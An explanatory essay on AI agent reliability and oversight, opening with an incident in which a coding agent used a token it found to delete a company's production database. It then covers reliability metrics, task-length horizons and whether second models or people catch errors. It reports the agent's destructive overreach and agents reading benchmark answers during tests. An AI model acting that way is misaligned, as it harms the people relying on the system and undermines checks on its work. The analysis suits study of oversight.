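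PocketOS had kept its recent backups on the same volume. Its founder, Jer Crane, thought at first that the newest recoverable copy was three months old, and some rental companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Two days after the deletion, Railway's chief executive contacted Crane, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

People who doubt that human safeguards carry over to language models can point out that PocketOS had already taken two obvious precautions. According to Information Age, Crane wrote that the company was running "the best model the industry sells" and had given it explicit safety rules. Neither the model's ability nor the rules prevented the deletion. When critics said that he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Most engineers whose login failed in a test system would ask a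 colleague for the right one, and would be unlikely to try a key from an unrelated file on a command that destroys data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab argues from the incident that agents' interpretations of their tasks can drift. An agent may treat a test system and a live one alike, where a person would know that a business depends on the live one. People who realise they have made a mistake usually stop and ask for help, but an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Abdelwahab bases these remarks on Railway's experience with its customers and gives no data. Railway also had some reason to stress the agent's part, since its own system had carried out the command.

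When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, even though it resembles the frank report that a just culture tries to encourage. A model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out.

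On the fallible-worker view, PocketOS and Railway had made the accident possible long before the agent started work. The token gave access to PocketOS's entire Railway account, far more than the job required, and someone had left it in a file. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly to the system, as the agent's was, took effect at once. The backups were stored with the data they were meant to protect. Reason would call these latent conditions, and a tired engineer or a faulty script could have set off the same accident. Jones sees the accident as "the same type of mistake we've seen humans make", a failure to double-check or ask for a second pair of eyes.

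Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blame Crane. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, adds that Cursor asks a person to approve every action it takes through an outside tool unless the user exempts that tool, and that people such as the PocketOS team turn this protection off. Cockpit crews take a similar shortcut when they do a checklist from memory.

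The recovery and the repairs also fit this reading. Railway keeps off-site copies of its customers' data in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, a precaution unrelated to AI. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions and plans to make clearer how much access each kind of token gives. Both changes protect customers from their own staff as well as from agents.

One incident can't decide between these readings, because the agent behaved oddly and the safeguards were also poor. No one knows how many agents have come across a similar token and left it alone. But the case helps to distinguish safeguards that work whether or not the operator cooperates, such as a token with narrow permissions or a delayed deletion, from those that work only if the operator follows them, such as a written rule or the expectation that someone working on a test system will leave the live one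 alone. Both sides want more of the first kind, but these can't remove all the risk, because an operator with enough power to repair a critical system usually has enough to damage it. For the remaining risk, organisations have relied on the judgement of the people they admit and on colleagues who check their work.

### Three questions of fact

Whether that reliance makes sense for models depends partly on how well their test scores predict which tasks they will fail. If a model fails mostly on difficult tasks, as people tend to, an employer could use its scores to decide which tasks to give it. But a model whose errors are scattered across easy and difficult tasks could fail on something simple despite an excellent average, and the employer would learn more from repeated trials of the same task than from a single score.

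The sides also disagree about whether checks catch a model's errors. An approval step protects a database only if the approver reads the command and can recognise a bad one. A second model can check far more commands than a person can, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

Finally, the two answers differ on whether models have anything equivalent to accountability and experience. An engineer who deletes a database will remember it for years and may lose their job. A model faces no such penalty, and what it learns from an accident depends on what its developers and users change afterwards.

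## Whether a model's test scores show how reliably it will act

A licensing examination covers only a small part of what a reactor operator has to do, and the examiner infers the rest. The inference works because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. Someone who can explain why water boils when the pressure falls can almost certainly read a gauge too, so nobody tests that. Human memory is also too limited for most candidates to memorise the answer to everything an examiner might ask, so a high score usually reflects some understanding. Even so, ability tests predict people's performance at work only moderately.

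A language model's skills can be much more uneven than a person's, and its training data may have included the test questions with their answers. An agent can also find the answers during the test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where Rabanser and colleagues update their results, reports that this happened on GAIA, a test in which agents browse the web and work with files. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that held a copy of the answers. The answers were also in a file the agent could access, and the locations of other files revealed the name of the test. The team has since fixed all three problems.

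Also, tasks that people find harder are not always harder for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks with the time each task takes a person. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than half an hour. A manager who chooses work for a model based on how hard people find it will therefore misjudge some tasks.

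The research group Epoch AI compared test scores with work more directly by giving six models tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A model that passed the written exam for a reactor operator's licence would have shown that it can answer such questions, but an employer would still need to know whether it responds correctly to the same alarm every time. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure this separately from accuracy, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. They split their four properties into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

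| Property | Measure | What the researchers compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of one task |
| | Action types | The mix of actions in different runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and other resources used in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools |
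| | Environment | Accuracy before and after changes such as reordered data |
| | Wording | Accuracy before and after rephrasing the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| | Brier score | Stated confidence and the result of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
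| | Harm severity | How serious the agent's violations were |

If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The first version of the paper used a formula that wrongly gave zero to every task with a mixed result. Four readers pointed this out, and Princeton now uses the formula above. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with a business-advice chatbot that New York City launched in 2024. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different wrong answers.

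Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. For calibration, the researchers group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with larger groups given more weight. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so uninformative confidence gives a score of about 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

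An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination. If it claims 75 per cent confidence on every task and gets 75 per cent of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which tasks to check.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety by having a language model check the record of each task for broken rules. The model rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity among the tasks with violations. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, because they think an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent should not get a high score.

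The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The other 24 were left out because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also rephrased each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of one in five, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

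### How the more accurate agents scored

Across models released over 18 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at a task they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

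Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Princeton has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

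The correlations below, calculated from the published scores of 15 agents, also give a rough idea of how well accuracy predicts each kind of reliability.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.9 |
| Compliance | 0.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.4 |
| Harm severity | 0.3 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.1 |

The overall reliability score has a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy, so a model's ability is related to its reliability. Part of this relation is arithmetic, though. If an agent always reports 95 per cent confidence, it is off by 78 percentage points when it is right 17 per cent of the time, but by 15 points when it is right 80 per cent of the time. It looks better calibrated as it becomes more accurate, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The sample is also small, with fifteen agents,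 several from the same company, so only the large differences in the table deserve much weight.

The relation between accuracy and compliance is easier to take at face value. The least accurate agent broke a rule in 33 per cent of tasks and the most accurate in 1 per cent. But accuracy is a poor guide to how severe the remaining violations are. The first version of the paper described most of them as low to moderate in severity. On the tracker, harm scores range from 0.39 to 0.88, and ten of the 15 agents score 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was about medium severity or worse.

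The most accurate agent gets 80 per cent of tasks right, but its discrimination score is 0.54, the joint lowest, and its calibration score is 0.80. An agent that reported full confidence every time would get nearly the same figures. Another agent gets 75 per cent of tasks right but scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination. Both would pass a threshold of 70 per cent accuracy, but the second would be much easier to supervise because the confidence it reports gives some indication of where its errors are.

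### Guessing when a model does not know

Factual questions are a simpler test of whether a model recognises its limits, because it can decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models such questions and calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often they guess when they cannot answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

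Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the remaining 30, so it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions, and a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only 4 per cent of those 30, so it gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions. A test that counts only correct answers would give both models the same score.

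GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two leaders on Epoch's index, so high ability evidently does not ensure that a model will admit ignorance. The figures are also evidence against treating confident error as a fixed property of language models, as Schneier and Sanders nearly did in early 2025. Rates among leading models range from 4 to 59 per cent, so the choice of model matters a great deal, and an employer could set a maximum guessing rate as a condition of access.

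Passing such a threshold would still be indirect evidence of how reliably a model acts as an agent. Artificial Analysis measures recall of facts, while an agent has to notice when it does not know which database a command will affect. A model that declines too readily is also a problem, because somebody else must then do the work.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Many jobs are longer than most test questions. If any wrong step spoils the result, an agent's chance of completing *n* independent steps correctly is *pⁿ*, where *p* is its chance of getting each one right. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The table shows how many steps an agent could take before its chance of success fell below each level.

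| Success per step | 50% chance | 80% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

To complete a 69-step job 99 times in 100, the agent could make only about one error in every 6,900 steps. An agent that makes one error in every 1,000 steps would fail at the job about 7 per cent of the time, yet a test with a few hundred questions would probably not distinguish between the two.

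Real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures their length by how long they take a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fitted the same arithmetic, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute, and *h* is its 50 per cent horizon, then its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

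2^(−*t*/*h*).

The formula predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing a one-hour task has a one in four chance of finishing a two-hour task. It also predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter.

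People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gives is that the results combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, and the stronger ones who remain fail at a lower rate.

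### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula that allows the failure rate to change:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. With *k* equal to 1 the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller *k* it falls as the task goes on. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the values are about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Every model was clearly below 1. So if an agent and a group of people had the same 50 per cent horizon, the people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

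*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of this kind cannot reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, and that on the other half it has an even chance of failing in each hour. It will complete 75 per cent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 per cent of two-hour tasks and 56 per cent of three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate drops from 25 per cent in the first hour to 17 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, although the risk within each task stays constant. Ord's explanation for the human results is similar, but relies on differences in people's ability rather than in task difficulty.

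Zhao then tested two openly available reasoning models on a task in which a program could check every step. In four experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, the models did the same opening steps either as a short task or as the start of one twice as long. They were less accurate on those steps in the longer version each time. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read rather than from the extra work itself. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that used repeated runs to correct METR's data for differences in difficulty and found that the failure rate rises during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise finds that failures accelerate, and that in some cases performance collapses within sixteen steps that the agent chose for itself. It advises companies to assume a shorter safe length than the constant-rate formula gives.

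The evidence from within tasks is more convincing than the shape of METR's curves because it comes from the same work at different lengths. But Zhao's task was artificial, and the models tested were not the most capable. It is sensible for a company to break a long job into short ones, give the agent only the information each part needs, and check each result before starting the next part. This helps only if somebody can recognise a bad intermediate result.

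### From an even chance to 99 per cent

METR's horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

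Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements on 20 November with a new collection that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

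METR's headline figures refer to a 50 per cent chance of success, which would be useless for running a reactor. If the 50 per cent horizon is now 40 hours, the two formulas give these horizons for higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
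| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3½ minutes | 3 seconds |

Measurements partly support the 80 per cent row. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. The lower rows are extrapolations. METR fits a third kind of curve, and Ord reports that it puts the 99 per cent horizon 20 times higher than the Weibull curve does, with no way to tell from the data which is right. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them, because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Nguyen and Fithian's finding adds to the doubt, because if two-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally difficult for a model, it is hard to tell from the data where between them its success rate passes 99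 per cent.

Even the 50 per cent time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The claim that models are improving fast is therefore safer than claims about which tasks they can now do.

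The trend suggests that high reliability follows with a delay. If the failure rate is constant, the 99 per cent horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50 per cent horizon does. In 2025, when horizons doubled every seven months, Ord estimated this delay at roughly four years. At 3.6 months per doubling, it is under two years. On the Weibull curve, it would be about ten doublings, or three years at the same rate. A manager who rejects models today as unreliable would need to reconsider fairly soon.

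METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so an experienced employee might need much less time for a task METR counts as two hours. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

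*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one writer's calculation, and the companies may not define success as METR does. But even if the calculation overstated the gap tenfold, the benchmark-based horizons would still be more than three times as long. Running a critical system is also more like a company's daily work than a self-contained programming exercise.

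### Which tasks a model will fail

An employer can keep a model away from the tasks it fails only if it fails the same ones each time. METR reports that this is partly true. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated runs of the same task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

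Failures are therefore less random than Schneier and Sanders suggested. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. A manager might not have guessed which tasks those were, but could have found them by having the model try each task a few times.

The mixed tasks are harder to manage. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what share of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

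error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and all variance if its answers scatter around the right one. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, using science and general-knowledge questions and real programming problems.

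When the models reasoned or acted for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. This was partly because they reason longer about harder questions. But even among runs of the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were less consistent with one another, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. An unusually long run could therefore be a warning that another attempt might end differently.

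Whether more capable models err more consistently depends on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, variance, the unpredictable part of the error, made up the same share of the total as in smaller models or a larger one, though this trend was noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.15, of which 0.08 is variance. The large model is clearly better, but more than half of its error is unpredictable, compared with a quarter of the small model's. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. All the models they tested date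 from 2025 or earlier, so the prediction still needs testing on much stronger ones.

Whether it helps to ask a model several times also depends on how much of its error is bias and how much is variance. With o4-mini, averaging the answers from several runs reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs and left the bias unchanged. Averaging ten diagnoses of a leak would remove most of the scatter, but not a misconception that appeared in all ten. The method suits questions better than actions, because an agent can propose ten ways of repairing a database, but if it carries out one that deletes the data, it can't go back and average the results.

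Researchers at Princeton recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they let an agent work without human review. This would be a threshold for reliability rather than ability, and it is more practical for models than for people because models can be tested repeatedly. The tests would need many more than METR's usual six runs per task, since a model with a true success rate of 90 per cent would pass all six more than half the time. To be 95 per cent sure that a model fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 successes in a row. One in 1,000 is also SPAR-H's base error rate for a person carrying out a simple action, but no plant could verify that rate by making one operator repeat the action 3,000 times.

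The company would have to repeat the trials whenever the developer changed the model, and the trials would have to include the unusual conditions that lead to accidents. If PocketOS had run its routine task thousands of times in a test environment with no stray token in the files, the agent would have had no opportunity in those runs to delete the production database.

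## Whether a second person or a second model catches the error

Nobody reviewed the command that deleted PocketOS's database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The usual remedy is a second checker, and the arithmetic behind it is attractive. If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100, and their misses are unrelated, the share of errors that both miss is only

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

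A second checker would then catch 99 per cent of the errors that get past the first. An ability threshold could hardly achieve as much, since Patriot operators in the highest aptitude category had 29 per cent fewer defended assets hit than those in the lowest.

Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates is valid only if the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. This is often untrue because some errors are hard for everyone to see and colleagues influence each other.

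### Dependence in the control room

Nuclear risk analysts correct for this with formulas from a 1983 handbook called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which is also the source of many of SPAR-H's numbers. As Yang and Park (2026) explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, the analyst starts with *k*, the chance that someone would fail at a task if it were unconnected to the previous task. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of failure when the previous task has failed. The table applies the formulas to two checkers who would each miss 1 error in 100 on their own.

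| Dependence | Formula | Second checker also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

All five are versions of one formula,

chance of a second miss = *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*,

where the degree of dependence *d* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the second checker simply repeated the first one's error with probability *d* and otherwise worked independently.

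Under high dependence, both checkers miss an error about 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. The second checker's ability also makes almost no difference. If *k* fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, both would still miss about 1 error in 200. A plant that raised its ability threshold for checkers would therefore gain little, unless more able checkers were also less likely to repeat a colleague's error. The formula does not account for that possibility.

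Whaley and colleagues trace dependence between larger tasks to mindset. A crew forms a wrong picture of what is happening, and every later decision based on that picture is likely to be wrong too. New information from any source can break the dependence if it makes the crew correct the picture. When checkers stand at the operator's shoulder, an analyst using SPAR-H assumes at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third, unless there is a good reason not to. A third checker who would miss only 1 error in 100 when working alone is therefore expected to catch about half of what the others have missed.

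In their example of a dependent check, the operator and the checker know and trust each other and do not use a form. This complicates efforts to manage error through trust. Colleagues who trust each other report their own mistakes more readily, but they may also look less carefully for each other's.

The values of *d* are conventions. According to Yang and Park, the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated *d* from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor, and got values between 20 and 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. But at most two students failed both actions in any pair, and each pair was two actions by the same person, not an action and a check. The study shows a way to measure dependence but does not yet supply better values.

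### Different models, the same wrong answer

A model can check thousands of commands that no person has time to read, so companies often use one model to review another's work. This helps more when the two models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Matching errors are more dangerous than differing ones, because a disagreement would show that at least one model was wrong.

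Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

Later studies had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent.

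Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. When two checkers have the same error rate, the correlation between their errors equals the *d* of the nuclear formula, so the dependence between these models was slightly above THERP's "high" level.

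Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key were wrong on 3 questions in 100, accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions, which would make up more than a third of the errors of a model marked wrong on 8 in 100. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation among ten judges built on smaller models. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few mistakes in the key would affect their correlation less.

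### Choosing a different model or a better one

An obvious response is to pick a checker from another family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

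The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 openly available models to read each model's verdict on a claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula shows why. Two models that each accept 20 per cent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3 per cent. In this range, a more accurate checker helps more than a less correlated one, which is one argument for an ability threshold for models that check others.

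Hossain and colleagues found something similar. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models made many errors. When the researchers added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time on the main test, less than the 93.3 per cent that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves. The mixed panel did best on a second test, where the leading models were less accurate.

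Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

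### What a panel's agreement is worth

Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 items the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets the best member beat the panel.

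But a majority vote is a poor way to use such a panel when errors are serious. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 29 of those, or about one in eleven. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. A company that acted only on unanimous answers would let through about 29 errors instead of the majority's 280, but it would need people to decide the other 681 cases.

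Sometimes every model fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2 per cent. No method that picks one of the models' answers could have been right more than 94.8 per cent of the time. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same test, all of them failed on 12.7 per cent. With 67 models and a short list of options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, but an agent writing a database command has no list to guess from. Chen counts a problem as a joint failure even if the models gave different wrong answers, so checking for disagreement could still have caught some of these errors.

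### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, however, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without error. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error in 1,000 moves, a single attempt would contain about 1,050 errors.

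The researchers made every move a separate task. Each request to the model contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked only for the next move and the position it would produce. The system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), then

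chance that the right move wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If one vote in 1,000 were wrong, a lead of two would give the system a 35 per cent chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give it a 99.9 per cent chance. If one vote in 100 were wrong, it would need a lead of four for a 99 per cent chance. The researchers required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

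The steps had to be small so that enough of the model's answers would match in each vote. If the model produced 100 moves at a time and got each one right 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of its answers would be entirely correct, and the system would need far more votes to settle on one. The computation the method needs rises exponentially with the number of moves in each vote.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model chose a particular wrong move 60 per cent of the time, voting until one move led by three would select that move 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a larger lead would select it more often.

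The model's errors on this task were mostly random, even though taking all the votes from one model seems the arrangement most likely to produce shared errors. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model had become confused. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

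Voting therefore suits errors like the wrong button at Davis-Besse, which the same operator would probably not press on a second attempt, but not errors like the misreading at Three Mile Island, which followed from what the crew had learned. Kim and Kohli mostly measured errors like the misreading, and Meyerson and colleagues had largely removed them by supplying a correct strategy. Someone diagnosing a broken database has to work out the strategy, and several acceptable repairs may use different commands. Voting might not have saved PocketOS either, because most runs of its agent might also have chosen to delete the volume.

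### People who review a model's work

If models tend to share their misconceptions, a person might be a better check than a second model. People's errors seem to be less alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli's calculation gives human annotators the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the models' figure. That comparison favours people because the majority view of 100 annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake most people shared counted as correct. Neither study's figures measure how often a person misses the same error as a model, which is what matters when a person reviews a model's work.

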